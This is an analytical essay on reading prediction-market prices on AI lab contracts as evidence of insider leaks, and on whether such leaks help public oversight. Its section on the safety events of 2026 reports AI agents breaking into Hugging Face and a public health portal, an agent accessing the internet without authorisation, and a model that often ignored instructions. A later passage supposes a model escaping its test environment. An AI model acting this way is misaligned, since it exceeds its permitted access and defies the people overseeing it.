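*Information Leakage at Population Scale* applies the score to Polymarket contracts from October 2020 to April 2026. It covers military and diplomatic action, regulatory decisions and corporate news, three areas where Nechepurenko thinks insider trading is plausible. Every candidate contract had at least $50,000 in volume, but very few produced a usable score.

| Condition | Contracts left |
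|---|---|
| Candidates | 12,708 |
| A program could classify how the contract resolves | 2,375 |
| The contract was not on a deadline that passed without the event | 1,151 |
| Language models found a sufficiently certain date for the event | 442 |
| A full price record exists | 358 |
| The score meets the conditions on prices and timing | 88 |
| The score changes little when the news time shifts by up to a day | 12 |

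Most candidates dropped out at the first step, and many of them should never have been in the study. The program sorted contracts into the three areas by keyword, and it misclassified matches in the video game Counter-Strike as military strikes. In a sample of ten contracts that were labeled regulatory and dropped out at this step, seven were bets on basketball statistics.

The dates are unreliable too. Nechepurenko had a second company's language model look up the events for 50 contracts. It gave the same date in 26 of the 45 cases he could compare, or 58%, well below his target of 90%.

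The score can depend heavily on the date chosen for the event. A contract on whether American forces would enter Iran by 30 April 2026 opened at 25 cents. Nechepurenko dates the event to an American military operation on 3 April. The price before then was 33.5 cents, which gives a score of +0.113. But traders doubted that the operation counted under the rules, and the price fell almost to zero before the contract resolved YES on 9 April. Using the price one hour before resolution gives a score of −0.331. The paper sets the event at exactly midnight, which suggests that the search found a day but not an hour. The average price on 3 April was 26 cents, which would give a score of only about 0.01.

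This was the only one of 18 contracts on the Iran conflict that the paper could score, and the later study leaves it out because the date is too uncertain. Disputes over what counts as a release could create the same problem for contracts on AI models.

The score also fails in the cases where it would be most useful. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* includes the 32 contracts in Nechepurenko's inventory of suspected insider trading, but only one of them, on the approval of Bitcoin funds, has a score. That score is 0.012, which means almost no leak, and it is not robust to the choice of news time. Three contracts on Google's search list were excluded at the first step, so the study has no score for the best-documented case at an AI developer.

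Across the 88 contracts, the median score is −0.42, or −0.21 after the adjustment. Taken literally, this means prices usually moved away from the right answer before the news. The 12 robust scores have a median of −0.19, or −0.16 adjusted, but 12 contracts are too few to support a conclusion about three such different areas.

The study also seems to have adjusted some contracts unsuitably. Its second step removed 1,224 contracts, exactly the number that the first paper classes as deadline contracts, all of which had ended NO. The remaining contracts include some on events with a fixed date, such as the Oscar for a short film. There is no reason for the Oscar contract's price to fall as the ceremony approaches, but the adjustment raises its score from 0.82 to 0.96.

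An earlier trial did no better. Nechepurenko compared 725 contracts from the three areas with 683 others, mostly on sports, and found positive scores more often in the second group, where he expected informed trading to be rarer. He used the price 24 hours before resolution as the price before the news. That works for a contract on a football match, which resolves soon after the match ends, but political news often comes out days before a contract resolves.

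All these papers are preprints by a single author, and they mention no published confirmation of the results by other researchers. He has published data and code, so others can check the results. None of the papers reports a score for a contract on an AI lab. The population study pools its corporate contracts, which include some on product launches and AI model rankings, with military ones. A separate dataset of 4,801 scored contracts, released with the Iran paper, may contain some on AI labs.

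### Searching for informed traders

Studies of traders avoid the problem of dating the news, or at least depend on it less. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, compares the main ones. Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (2026), examine pairs of one wallet and one market. They combine five signs of informed trading into a single measure:

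- a bet that is large compared with other people's
- a bet that is large compared with the trader's usual ones
- a profit
- a purchase shortly before the event
- trading in only one direction

*Information Leakage at Population Scale* reports that Mitts and Ofir flagged 210,718 pairs with a total profit of about $143 million. According to Nechepurenko's first paper, however, they screened roughly that many pairs, which would mean they flagged fewer. If they flagged all 210,718, the average profit was about $680 per pair, far less than in the publicised cases.

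The flagged trades won 69.9% of the time, more than 60 standard deviations above what random reshuffling of the data produced. That rules out pure chance, but the win rate could still reflect how the trades were selected. Mitts and Ofir use profit as one of the five signs, so the screen is more likely to flag bets that won. Suppose 10,000 people with no inside information open new wallets and each place one large bet at even odds just before a launch. About 5,000 will win, and a screen that required a profit would flag only them, with a win rate of 100%. Using profit as only one of five signs weakens this effect but does not remove it.

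A trader's win rate also means little without the prices paid. Somebody with no special knowledge who buys shares at 70 cents should win about 70% of the time. Screening traders by profit tends to miss insiders who lose.

Gómez-Cram and colleagues (2026) try to separate skill from luck. As Nechepurenko explains, they simulate each account's history 10,000 times, keeping its events, contracts, amounts, prices and times but choosing at random whether it bought or sold. All the account's bets on one event change direction together. They call an account skilled if its real profit exceeds at least 95% of the simulated profits. The 3.14% of accounts that pass are the group that does most to make prices accurate.

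Up to 5% of accounts could pass such a test by luck alone, so the 3.14% is weak evidence of skill by itself. Dividing the events into two sets gives better evidence. Of the accounts that looked skilled in one set, 44% also looked skilled in the other, compared with about 10% in similar studies of mutual fund managers. Some traders evidently have a lasting advantage, but lucky winners took about 69% of the platform's gains, which is another reason not to treat profit as a sign of inside information.

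The test cannot identify somebody who bets on only one launch. With four events, there are only 16 combinations of directions, so random guessing would produce a perfect record one time in 16, or about 6%. The main analysis therefore requires at least ten events, which selects for people who trade often. It also takes as given which events they bet on and when, although an insider's advantage may lie mostly in knowing when to bet.

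Skill also does not imply that a trader has secret information. A sports fan can pass a test for skill by reading injury reports quickly, and Rishab Jain could pass one by searching through Google's code.

The team uses a separate rule to find insiders who bet only once. It flags accounts that opened within seven days before an event, traded only on that event, and stopped once it was over. They must also have traded at least $1,000 and profited by at least $1,000. This rule identifies the 1,950 suspected insiders, whose median profit was $2,758 and mean profit about $15,000. Together they made roughly $29 million, a fifth of Mitts and Ofir's total.

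The rule selects only accounts that made money, so most of their bets had to be right. This helps explain why the direction of their bets strongly predicts how contracts end, which Nechepurenko takes as a sign that the rule identifies real insiders. A fairer test would apply the same conditions without the profit requirement and count how many of the accounts lost money. Curious newcomers, regular traders who want secrecy, and people collecting sign-up bonuses also open new wallets, so the rule can select them too.

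### What the studies imply for AI contracts

AI contracts make up a small part of the data behind these results. Nechepurenko reports that sports, politics and cryptocurrency account for about nine tenths of Polymarket's volume in the Gómez-Cram study, with technology, culture, economics and finance making up the rest. The share of skilled traders could be much higher or lower in contracts on model releases than in the data overall. Neither team had released its list of flagged wallets when he wrote, so he could not count how many had bet on AI labs.

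Gómez-Cram and colleagues' two rules would also miss some employees. Someone who bets on three of their employer's launches has traded too many events for the rule on new accounts and too few for the test of skill. Mitts and Ofir's screen could catch this person, but only by relying partly on profits.

Delays are the largest gap for anyone interested in safety. If an employee buys NO after a failed safety test and the company misses the date, the contract resolves NO and is excluded from the population study. Nechepurenko suggests a mirror-image score for such cases but reports no results for it in his papers. Insiders' selling would also be hard to detect. In the example with a 2% hazard, the price should fall from 45 to 18 cents in twenty days anyway, so if insiders' selling took it to 8 cents, only the last ten cents of the fall would be unusual.

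The contract score is practical for studying AI labs because it needs only prices and the time of the news. Outsiders could calculate it for Polymarket and also for Kalshi, which does not publish its traders' identities. To separate leaks from research, they would have to record the first public trace of each model and measure how far the price had moved by then. These studies don't include that measurement for AI releases, so their results don't show how much of a typical rise before a launch comes from employees and how much from people reading public code.

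These studies also leave out false alarms. The scores are mostly calculated for events that happened, and the searches for insiders favour winning bets. Someone watching a live price needs to know how often similar jumps were not followed by the predicted event, and none of these studies gives that figure for AI contracts.

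## How to read a sudden price move

When a release contract jumps thirty cents in an afternoon and no announcement explains it, an observer can ask whether someone with confidential information traded, and then what that person knew. Evidence that an insider traded doesn't show what the insider knew, though people tend to answer both questions at once. An employee may buy because the press team has booked a studio for Thursday, without knowing how the model did in its tests. A rival lab could correctly infer from the purchase that an insider had traded, but it would be guessing if it also concluded that the tests had gone well.

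### What else can move the price

A public clue, such as a model's name in an app's code, can move a price as sharply as an insider can. Half-public clues are harder to trace. A few paying customers may see an unreleased model in a menu for ten minutes, or a rumour may spread through a chat group of two hundred people. Someone who searches the open web the next day will find no sign of either, so the jump looks like insider trading even though nobody at the lab placed a bet.

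In a thin market, a single order may cause a sudden price move. Orrery's *Will Gemini 3.2 not be released by May 31?* shows a contract that fell 20.5 points on a day when only $2,900 was traded. The open orders totaled $3,500.

Copy traders can enlarge any of these moves, and websites make copying easy. PolyPulse's *Gemini 3.5 released by May 31?* (2026) displays the positions of "smart wallets", its term for wallets with a record of profitable trades. About 80 days before the deadline, it tracked 11 of them in this contract, with $3,800 in volume, and most were on YES. A visitor who copied the majority by buying YES would have pushed up the price without knowing anything about Gemini.

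A clarification of the rules can also move the price when nothing has changed at the lab. Suppose a lab has opened a waitlist for its new model, and the contract trades at 50 cents because traders doubt that a waitlist counts as a release. If the exchange then posts a note that it does count, the price rises to nearly a dollar. Finally, someone may move the price on purpose, for instance to make a rival believe that a launch is near or to sell shares to people who copy the trade.

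| Cause | What an observer would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Insider | Buying before any public trace, perhaps from new wallets |
| Public or half-public clue | A post, file or screenshot older than the move, and many buyers |
| Large order in a thin market | One or two trades, and little change in contracts with other dates |
| Copy traders | One purchase by a wallet with a following, then similar ones soon after |
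| Clarified rule | A new note on the contract, and no change in contracts with other wording |
| Manipulation | Buying at prices that make little sense for profit, or loud publicity for the new price |

### How likely an insider is

An observer can combine these possibilities using Bayes' rule. Suppose that insiders cause 10% of the jumps in contracts on AI labs, and that the observer finds no public explanation for 60% of those jumps and 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 jumps, insiders cause 100. The observer finds no public explanation for 60 of those and 180 of the other 900. Insiders therefore caused 60 of the 240 unexplained jumps, or 25%.

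In general, if insiders cause a share π of all jumps, and the search fails in a share s of insider cases and t of the others, the probability of an insider after a failed search is

π·s / (π·s + (1 − π)·t).

Nobody has measured these three numbers for AI contracts, so it is worth seeing how much the answer depends on them.

| Insiders' share of all jumps | Search fails, insider cases | Search fails, other cases | Chance of an insider |
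|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| 2% | 60% | 20% | 6% |
| 30% | 60% | 20% | 56% |
| 10% | 90% | 20% | 33% |
| 10% | 60% | 50% | 12% |
| 10% | 60% | 5% | 57% |

The observer can do little about the first two columns, but the third depends mostly on how well they search. Someone who reads only the news will miss clues in code repositories and chat groups, so an unexplained jump will mean little. Finding an explanation doesn't rule out an insider, because public traces appear in the last days before a launch whether or not an employee is betting. With the original numbers, 40 of the 760 explained jumps, about 5%, come from insiders.

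More evidence can raise the figure. If a cluster of new wallets appears in 40% of the unexplained jumps caused by insiders and 10% of the others, the counts fall to 24 and 18, and the chance of an insider rises from 25% to 57%. But a burst of volume, a fast rise and a cluster of new wallets may all come from one buyer who split an order, and treating them as separate evidence would then overstate the chance of an insider.

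People remember and write about the jumps that proved right, which distorts these estimates. Suppose the event follows 80% of the 60 unexplained insider jumps and 40% of the 180 others. Then 48 insider jumps and 72 others prove right, or 120 of the 240. A journalist who collects striking cases afterwards will find those 120 and pass over the rest, so jumps will seem always to prove right when only half did. Insiders will also account for 40% of the collection, although someone watching an unexplained jump live should have put the chance that an insider caused it at 25%.

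As Nechepurenko points out, the main screens for insider trading share this weakness because they rely on profit. An observer can avoid it by recording every jump above a fixed size on the day it happens, along with a guess at the cause, and scoring the guesses later.

### The rise before GPT-5.5

The GPT-5.5 contract shows that a plausible cause of a price move can turn out to have come after it. The price of a release by 23 April 2026 rose to 93%, which Miller links to a leak from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 22 April that the leak had happened a few hours earlier. Some Codex users could briefly see GPT-5.5 in the model menu, next to unfamiliar names such as "arcanine", and a few managed to try it.

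But the price had already reached 87% on 17 April, up from 64% a week before, according to *OpenAI Executive Changes Impact Market Outlook for GPT-5.5 Release* (Miller, 2026). So unless the price dropped in between, the leak accounts for only the last six points. Miller's two articles, published six days apart, both give 64% as the price a week earlier, so at least one of those figures is probably out of date.

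The first 23 points are harder to explain. The market was thin enough on 17 April for $170 to move the price by five points. At that rate, less than $800 of buying could have produced the whole rise, if nobody sold against it. The buyers may have been insiders, but they could also have expected a release because OpenAI was releasing models quickly. GPT-5.5 came only six weeks after GPT-5.4 (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*). PiunikaWeb also mentions earlier talk of a Thursday release but doesn't say when it began.

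Miller's article of 17 April instead connects the market with changes among OpenAI's executives, one of whom had moved to special projects while another was on medical leave. But such changes are a reason to expect a delay, and the price had gone up. An observer who accepts any headline from the same week as an explanation will find one for nearly every jump. To explain a move, the news has to come before it and be a reason for the price to move in that direction.

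By the evening of 22 April, traders hardly needed inside information to push the price up. A user on X had promised to buy a subscription if OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 on Thursday, and Sam Altman had replied with a salute emoji. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that Thursday, 23 April. Some people suspected that OpenAI had staged the Codex leak for publicity. If they were right, the last part of the rise reflected marketing rather than a leak the company didn't want.

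### The Gemini 3.5 jump

In May 2026 the contract on whether Google would release Gemini 3.5 by the end of the month rose much further. Several copies of its prices survive, but most are undated. Sorting them by trading volume puts them in chronological order, because volume can only grow. The first row below comes from Polymarket's *Gemini 3.5 released by...?*, the second from Struct, and the next two from the Indonesian and French versions of Polymarket's page, *Gemini 3.5 dirilis oleh...?* and *Gemini 3.5 publié par... ?*. The last comes from Orrery's *Gemini 3.5 released by May 31?* (2026).

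| Volume on the May contract | By 31 May | By 30 June | By 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| $192,000 | 8% | 11% | 24% |
| $278,000 | 66% | 73% | not shown |
| $316,000 | 79% | 87% | 88% |
| $365,000 | 72% | 79% | 89% |
| $427,000 | 83% | not shown | not shown |

Orrery's copy dates from 18 May and shows a 77-point rise in seven days, so the price was about 6 cents on 11 May. The Indonesian copy seems to date from 15 May, so most of the rise took place between those two dates. About $86,000 changed hands on the May contract between the first two copies, so one small order in an empty market is unlikely to have caused the rise.

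There were many public clues. On 5 May, TestingCatalog (2026) reported signs that Google would soon launch a "Gemini 3.x Flash", a new version of its faster, cheaper model, but did not give the full version number. *Gemini Pre-I/O Rumor Roundup* (Editor J, 2026) mentions a "Gemini 3.5 Pro" option that had briefly appeared in the settings of Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A post on X on 15 May claimed that Google had renamed Gemini 3.2 to 3.5, but the market price had probably already risen by then. Nokiapoweruser found Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google Cloud's price listings, at three times the price of the older Flash model. That discovery would explain the jump well if it came before the market moved, but the report has no clear date. The rise could have started with an employee or with anyone who saw the price list.

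A related contract helps to identify what the buyers had learned. At about the time of the first copy, Polymarket's *Gemini 3.2 released by...?* put the chance of a Gemini 3.2 release by 22 May at 96%. Another Polymarket page put the chance of a release on 19 May, the opening day of Google's annual I/O conference, at 91.5%, and listed "a surprise version skip" among the risks. Traders already expected a new Gemini model that day and thought it would be called 3.2, so the jump in the 3.5 contract was mainly about the name.

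The 3.2 contract stayed high when the 3.5 contract rose. Polymarket's *Gemini 3.2 released on...?* still shows a 91% chance of release on 19 May, apparently as of the 16th or 17th. If the 3.5 contract stood at 72% then, the prices implied at least a 91 + 72 − 100 = 63% chance that both would pay out. According to Struct, the 3.2 contract also covered direct successors to Gemini 3.1 with names such as 3.3 and 3.4, "etc.", so traders could reasonably expect one model called 3.5 to satisfy both contracts.

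Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the public at the conference on 19 May (Willison, *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, 2026), so the buyers were right. But a rival who read the jump as news of a breakthrough would have been wrong. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes the model as based on the earlier Gemini 3 Flash, and the model ranked ninth for text on the Arena leaderboard on 24 May (*Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, 2026). Traders had not expected a breakthrough either. When the 3.5 contract stood at 66%, they gave Google only a 19% chance of having the best model at the end of May.

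The "smart wallets" that PolyPulse tracked had bought the winning side in March at 34.5 cents. The shares then fell to about 6 cents before the jump, and many traders who had copied the wallets would probably have sold by then.

### A confident price that came to nothing

A leak can make traders too confident, as happened with GPT-5.6. In May 2026 a researcher spotted the model's name in a single entry of the Codex logs, and later files no longer contained it. WaveSpeed's *GPT-5.6 Just Showed Up in OpenAI's Codex Logs* (2026) reports that Polymarket priced a public release by 30 June at 89% on 13 May. OpenAI appears to have made the model generally available only on 9 July. Struct reproduces the rules of a related GPT-5.6 contract, which do not count a closed beta or other private access as a release. If the June contract had the same rules, it should have resolved NO, and somebody who bought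 at 89 cents hoping to make 11 would have lost the whole stake.

Most of the price did not come from the log entry. Orrery's *GPT-5.6 released by June 30, 2026?* (2026) shows the contract at 74 cents on 30 April, up 14 points in a day on $685 of trading. The entry also proved only that OpenAI had a model of that name in its systems, which is weak evidence of when the company would release it.

One miss doesn't prove the price was wrong, since events with an 89% chance should fail to happen about one time in nine. It also doesn't rule out trading by an insider, since an employee could have bought in May based on a real plan for June that the company later changed.

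### Whether manipulators can fool observers

Economists disagree about how much damage a manipulator can do. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds a manipulator to Kyle's model of insider trading. The manipulator has a target price and incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the price's distance from it. The other traders know only the target's mean and variance.

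In this model, the average target has no effect on the price. If traders expect a lab's friends to push its release contract up by ten cents, they discount the price by ten cents. Only the unexpected part of the manipulation remains, and it looks like random trading to everyone else. Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators* also argues that manipulators are noise traders, because their trades have nothing to do with the true value. More noise makes good information more profitable, so other traders put more effort into getting it, and the average price can become more accurate.

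The argument depends on that extra effort. In Kyle's model, where a single insider already knows everything, more noise trading doesn't make the price more accurate. Higher profits on a contract for a lab's launch date might lead more people to read code, or tempt more employees to bet. But if the only people who know the date refuse to trade, nobody can correct a wrong price.

Laboratory evidence is mixed. Overcoming Bias counts two experiments as confirming the theory, while Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, present experimental evidence against the belief that these markets withstand attack. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues studied observers who had to forecast an asset's value from its market price alone, roughly as someone outside an AI lab would. Seeing the price significantly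 improved their forecasts, although it reflected only part of what the traders knew. Traders who were given a stake in the observers' forecasts tried to manipulate the price.

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports the largest test in real markets. The experiment covered 817 yes-or-no markets on Manifold, a play-money site. The markets were on politics, wars, sport, AI and other subjects, and each had at least ten traders. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned each market to one of three treatments: buying YES until the price rose by five percentage points, buying NO until it fell by five, or placing no bet, as a control. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

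Other traders only partly reversed the bets' effect on prices, although the bets contained no information and an efficient market should have reversed it fully. The average gap between the YES and NO groups started at 10 points and was still 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. The 60-day gap was 5.9 points among markets that had not yet resolved.

Markets with more traders than the median reversed 33% of the change within a week, compared with 17% for the rest. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site, reversed 47%, compared with 23% for the others, though the evidence for this difference is weaker. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these features at random, so something else about the markets may explain the differences.

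Their explanation is that traders learn from the price. In their model, a trader whose own estimate is π sees a price p and adopts the estimate

λ·p + (1 − λ)·π,

where λ, here the rate of learning, lies between 0 and 1. (It is unrelated to Kyle's lambda.) Suppose a trader thinks a release has a 20% chance and a manipulator pushes the price to 50 cents. With λ = 0.5, the trader moves to 35%, so they will bet less against the new price and stop once it falls to about that level. With λ = 1, nobody bets against it at all. A forecast from another site gives traders something else to go by, which lowers λ.

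A false price move should last in contracts on a lab's secrets. Outsiders have little independent knowledge of the lab's plans and good reason to suspect that others know more, so they are likely to infer a lot from the price.

Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency exchangeable for dollars. They moved prices by four points, at an average cost of $15.72 per market, and other traders again reversed some but not all of the change. That trial followed prices for only about a week.

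Two differences limit how far these results apply to Polymarket. Manifold uses an automated market maker, so the price stays where a bet leaves it until somebody spends money to move it back. In an order book like Polymarket's, a seller can undo a jump just by posting a cheaper offer. The bets were also small enough to look plausible, and the researchers suspect a much larger move would convince fewer people.

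### A procedure for reading a move

Suppose a "released by June 30" contract falls from 70 to 40 cents one afternoon in early June. An observer could take these steps.

1. Find the time of the first large trade and compare it with the first public trace of a cause. Look in the app's code, the lab's public repositories, employees' posts, chat groups and the trade press, and check whether the exchange has added a note to the rules. A report that appears after the trade may only describe the fall. Suppose the search finds nothing.

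2. Check how much money moved the price. A fall of 30 cents on $300 of trades needs no explanation beyond one impatient seller, while the same fall on $50,000 from many wallets does. The displayed price may also have moved because somebody withdrew an offer. Suppose $20,000 changed hands.

3. Compare the other dates and other companies. Say "released by July 31" has slipped only from 85 to 80 cents and the December contract is still at 95. The chance of a June release has dropped by 30 points, and 25 of them have gone to July. If rival labs' release contracts fell at the same moment, the cause is probably something they share, such as a new regulation.

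4. Wait to see whether the move lasts. A price that returns to 70 cents within the hour suggests a clumsy order or a failed manipulation. A price that stays at 40 proves much less, because most of the effect of Rasooly and Rozzi's meaningless bets was still there after a week.

5. State the narrowest conclusion that fits. Here it is that traders now expect the launch in July, for a reason that isn't public.

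A sudden fall in the price does not show that the model failed a safety test, because any other cause of delay would produce the same fall. If failed safety tests cause 10% of delays at this lab and disappointing performance causes 25%, disappointing performance is the more likely explanation.

An observer may be able to rule out one of the causes by checking another contract. Suppose the lab can top the leaderboard at the end of July only with the new model, and the contract on the lab finishing first has gone from 34 to 32 cents. If the chance that the model ships by then has fallen from 85% to 80%, the chance of first place given a release was 34/85 = 40% and is now 32/80 = 40%, so traders don't expect a weaker model. If the observer rules out disappointing performance, the chance of a failed safety test rises from 10% to 10/75, or about 13%.

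The seller may not have been an insider. With a 25% chance of an insider and a 13% chance of a failed test, the probability that somebody sold because they knew of such a test is about 3%. That figure is too high, because many employees would learn the new date without learning the reason. A second, independent sign, such as an outside evaluator cancelling a talk, would change the estimate, but the estimate would then depend mainly on that sign.

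### When the price stays calm

A steady price is weak evidence that nothing is happening. On 11 May 2026 the market price implied roughly a 6% chance that Google would release Gemini 3.5 by the end of the month, and Google released it eight days later. Some employees were presumably already preparing price lists and product pages under that name, unless Google chose the name very late. They either didn't bet or bet too little to move the price.

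People who know a secret may also hold the price steady on purpose, as some of the buyers did before the 2023 statement on AI risk by agreeing not to pay more than 55%. Good and bad news can cancel out in the price if one employee learns that the tests went well and another learns that the data centre is late. The price of a deadline contract should fall gradually as time passes, so a price that stays flat for two weeks may already reflect good news.

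The same rule as before shows how little a calm week proves. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a lab has secretly paused training. If it has, its release contract visibly falls within a week in 10% of cases, because few people know and fewer bet. If it hasn't, the contract falls anyway in 5% of weeks. After a week without a fall, the chance of a pause is

0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 4.7%.

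The observer has learned little. A visible fall in price would have raised the chance of a pause to only 9.5%, so in this example a journalist or regulator who wants to know about a pause would do better to ask the lab.

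## Whether leaking prices help the public oversee AI labs

An AI lab's staff know what a new model can do, which safety tests it failed and whether training has stopped, while legislators, journalists and the public depend largely on what the lab publishes. They can ask the lab for more, but that works only if it answers truthfully and in time. If bets reveal some of what the staff know through a public market price, the leak may help outsiders oversee the lab even if it also harms the lab.

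### The case for leaks

*How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, applies this argument to AI labs. Its author expects prediction markets to keep policymakers and the public aware of what is happening inside the labs, because markets combine scattered public information and draw out what insiders know. An official who can't judge a technical evaluation can still notice that a price has risen from 10 to 60 cents. The author accepts that some information is dangerous to leak and that people may behave worse when they expect exposure, but thinks more transparency about capabilities and risks would help on balance.

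Employees might also reveal through bets what they would not say in an interview. Licon (2026), in *Prediction Markets Reward Insider Trading. They Should*, starts from the fact that people learn most of what they know from others, so it matters what those others gain by telling the truth. A geologist who correctly predicts an eruption wins acclaim, but a dealer who admits that a used car is a lemon loses the sale. Employees of an AI lab are often in the dealer's position, since being honest about a failed test can delay a product and lower the value of their own shares, whereas a bet pays them for being right.

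Licon got the idea at a lunch with Robin Hanson, the economist who devised the logarithmic market scoring rule. Hanson told him that prediction markets reward the insider trading that stock markets punish. In a 2024 remark quoted in *Prediction markets have an inescapable insider trading problem*, Hanson argued that accurate prices matter most, so insiders should be free to bet even if that drives some ordinary bettors away.

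Two law professors, Macey and Enriques (2026), reach a similar view in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* by comparing prediction markets with stock markets. Stock markets finance companies and hold people's savings, so insider trading there harms more people than the traders. A prediction market finances nothing, and every dollar one trader wins is a dollar another loses. Its main benefit to society is the information in its prices, which journalists, researchers and officials can read for free. Macey and Enriques would therefore leave well-informed traders alone unless they breach a duty to the source of their information. But an engineer who bets on an employer's secret plans breaches such a duty, so even this permissive rule would prohibit most of the leaks that the transparency argument relies on.

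Their evidence also suggests that insiders contribute little to the accuracy of prices. They cite a June 2026 version of the study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, in which the skilled minority of traders were each active in 78 markets on average and relied on public information. That version identifies 967 likely insiders, apparently using a different screen from the one that flagged 1,950 accounts. These likely insiders accounted for about 0.2% of trading volume and appeared in 6% of markets. The averages cover all of Polymarket, and an insider could matter much more in a single contract on a lab's secret. Still, if the pattern holds for AI, markets could help overseers mainly by rewarding outsiders who interpret public evidence well, which doesn't require leaks.

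It is unclear whether policymakers would act on the prices. The LessWrong post cites Joe Biden's replacement as a presidential candidate in 2024 as a big political decision based on market movements. But Biden withdrew after a poor debate, bad polls and weeks of pressure from his party, and the prices reflected all of these, so it is hard to credit the market with the decision.

Astral Codex Ten agrees that insider trading is bad for traders and good for people seeking information, but sees little sign that accurate prices have changed society. When protests broke out in Iran, a $6 million market gave a 20% chance that the supreme leader would be removed within weeks, yet news articles on the protests did not mention it. Perhaps people have not yet realized that the markets are useful, or officials' plans rarely depend on whether a chance is 20% or 40%. An AI regulator could avoid the second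 problem by deciding in advance what to do at a given price, such as requesting a lab's test records.

### The safety events of 2026

OpenAI's staff knew about several serious events in 2026 before the public did. In July the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade* reports that Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI as slow to report a June intrusion into a public health portal. On 20 September another agent accessed the internet without authorisation, and five days later OpenAI said it had partly suspended training of its most advanced systems. On 28 September the company abandoned a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model frequently ignored instructions.

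If insiders were betting on these events, some price should have moved between the event and its disclosure. Kalshi's contract on a safety pause is the obvious place to look, but the prices that ClearMarket and Solflare recorded for it date from around early June, before the training pauses of August and September. The contract may not have been open in September, because OpenAI's announcement of 18 August seems to have met its terms.

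A contract on the release of GPT-6 could have served as a proxy for the Hugging Face break-in. But 商傳媒 does not give the day of its July price, which may come from before or after the attack. Its next figure is from 19 August, when the public already knew about the attack and the slowdown of the model's release. It is unclear whether anyone could bet on the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, or on anything the intrusion into the health portal would have affected.

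These figures are too sparse to show whether any price moved before the public knew, so they neither support nor weaken the transparency argument.

A complete price history would still need careful reading. Orrery's copy of the GPT-6 contracts covers a day in August when $16,300 was traded across ten contracts, with no trade of $5,000 or more. The contracts moved by 1.8 points on average, but the September contract fell by 13.5. The effect of a leak in the five days before the September announcement would have had to stand out from swings of that size.

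Polymarket's trades are public, so a researcher could properly test any contracts it listed for leaks by comparing price moves before each disclosure with moves in ordinary periods of the same length. Four events would give only a rough answer. If one ordinary period in five contains a similar move, then even without any leak, such moves would precede at least two of the four events 18% of the time, and at least three less than 3% of the time. Only a very consistent pattern would therefore be convincing.

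### What a price leaves out and whom it pays

A market price shows how likely traders think an event is, but not why they think so. In October 2026, Polymarket announced that traders saw a 40% chance of Anthropic pausing training that month. 24/7 Wall St. told investors that the figure was far too high to ignore, because a pause would hurt suppliers of chips and data centres, but it did not explain why traders thought a pause was that likely. An overseer would want to know whether a model had escaped its test environment, a data centre had failed or the company was responding to political pressure, and a 40% price is consistent with any of these.

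Supporters can reply that prices only need to help a regulator decide when to ask questions. In the earlier example, a lab has a 5% chance of having secretly paused training, and the price of its release contract visibly falls in 10% of weeks with a pause and 5% of weeks without one. Out of 1,000 such weeks, 50 would include a pause. A regulator who phoned the lab after every fall would make about 53 calls and catch 5 pauses, compared with 2 or 3 if the same number of calls were made at random. Using the price nearly doubles the success rate of the calls, but the regulator still misses 45 pauses.

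The price can also differ from what traders believe. The LessWrong post asks how these markets work if traders take seriously the possibility of extinction or of losing their property. Suppose a trader puts the chance of an event at r, and a dollar is worth v times as much to that trader if the event happens as it is otherwise. The trader breaks even at a price of

r·v / (r·v + 1 − r).

If a catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening and would halve the value of money, a trader will pay only 11 cents for a YES share. If nobody would be alive to collect, the share is worth nothing, however likely the catastrophe is.

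The price can also be too high for a similar reason. Someone who owns chip shares may buy YES on a training pause as insurance, because the bet would pay out when the shares had fallen. With v at 1.5, a 30% chance of a pause justifies a price of 39 cents. Macey and Enriques report that few businesses use prediction markets as insurance so far, so insurance buying probably explains little of the 40% price for Anthropic. It could matter more if the markets grow.

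Another objection is that markets pay people for knowing an outcome early, whether or not it matters to the public. Hindustan Times describes a day trader, Foster McCoy, who noticed that other people had misread a leaderboard and bet $4,500 that Google would have the best model of August 2025. He made $10,000 within hours. The four suspected insider accounts that Drew describes in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* made their money on the launch date of GPT-5.2, which the public learned days later anyway. An employee who knows about both a launch date and a failed safety test can easily bet on the date but may find no contract for the test.

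The people who know the most important secrets are also the easiest to catch, because there are so few of them. Two thousand employees and partners may know a launch date, but perhaps twelve people have seen the results of a test for dangerous capabilities. If a new wallet bets heavily on a delay the morning after they see the results, the lab has only twelve people to question. A pseudonym offers some protection, and the employee could ask a friend to place the bet. But since March 2026, Polymarket's rules have banned trading on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and trading by anyone who can influence the outcome. The essay on the insider trading problem predicts that the exchange will eventually require every trader to prove their identity.

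OpenAI's dismissal of an employee and the prosecutions of a soldier and a Google engineer give insiders further reason to stay out of prediction markets. Licon rightly objects that punishing such people discourages them from sharing useful knowledge, but punishment also affects which insiders keep trading. An employee who is frightened by a test result and wants to warn the public has little reason to risk prosecution for a bet that doesn't mention the test. Someone who only wants money may accept the risk. The insiders who still trade are therefore more likely to be those who want money, and they will trade on whichever secret pays best.

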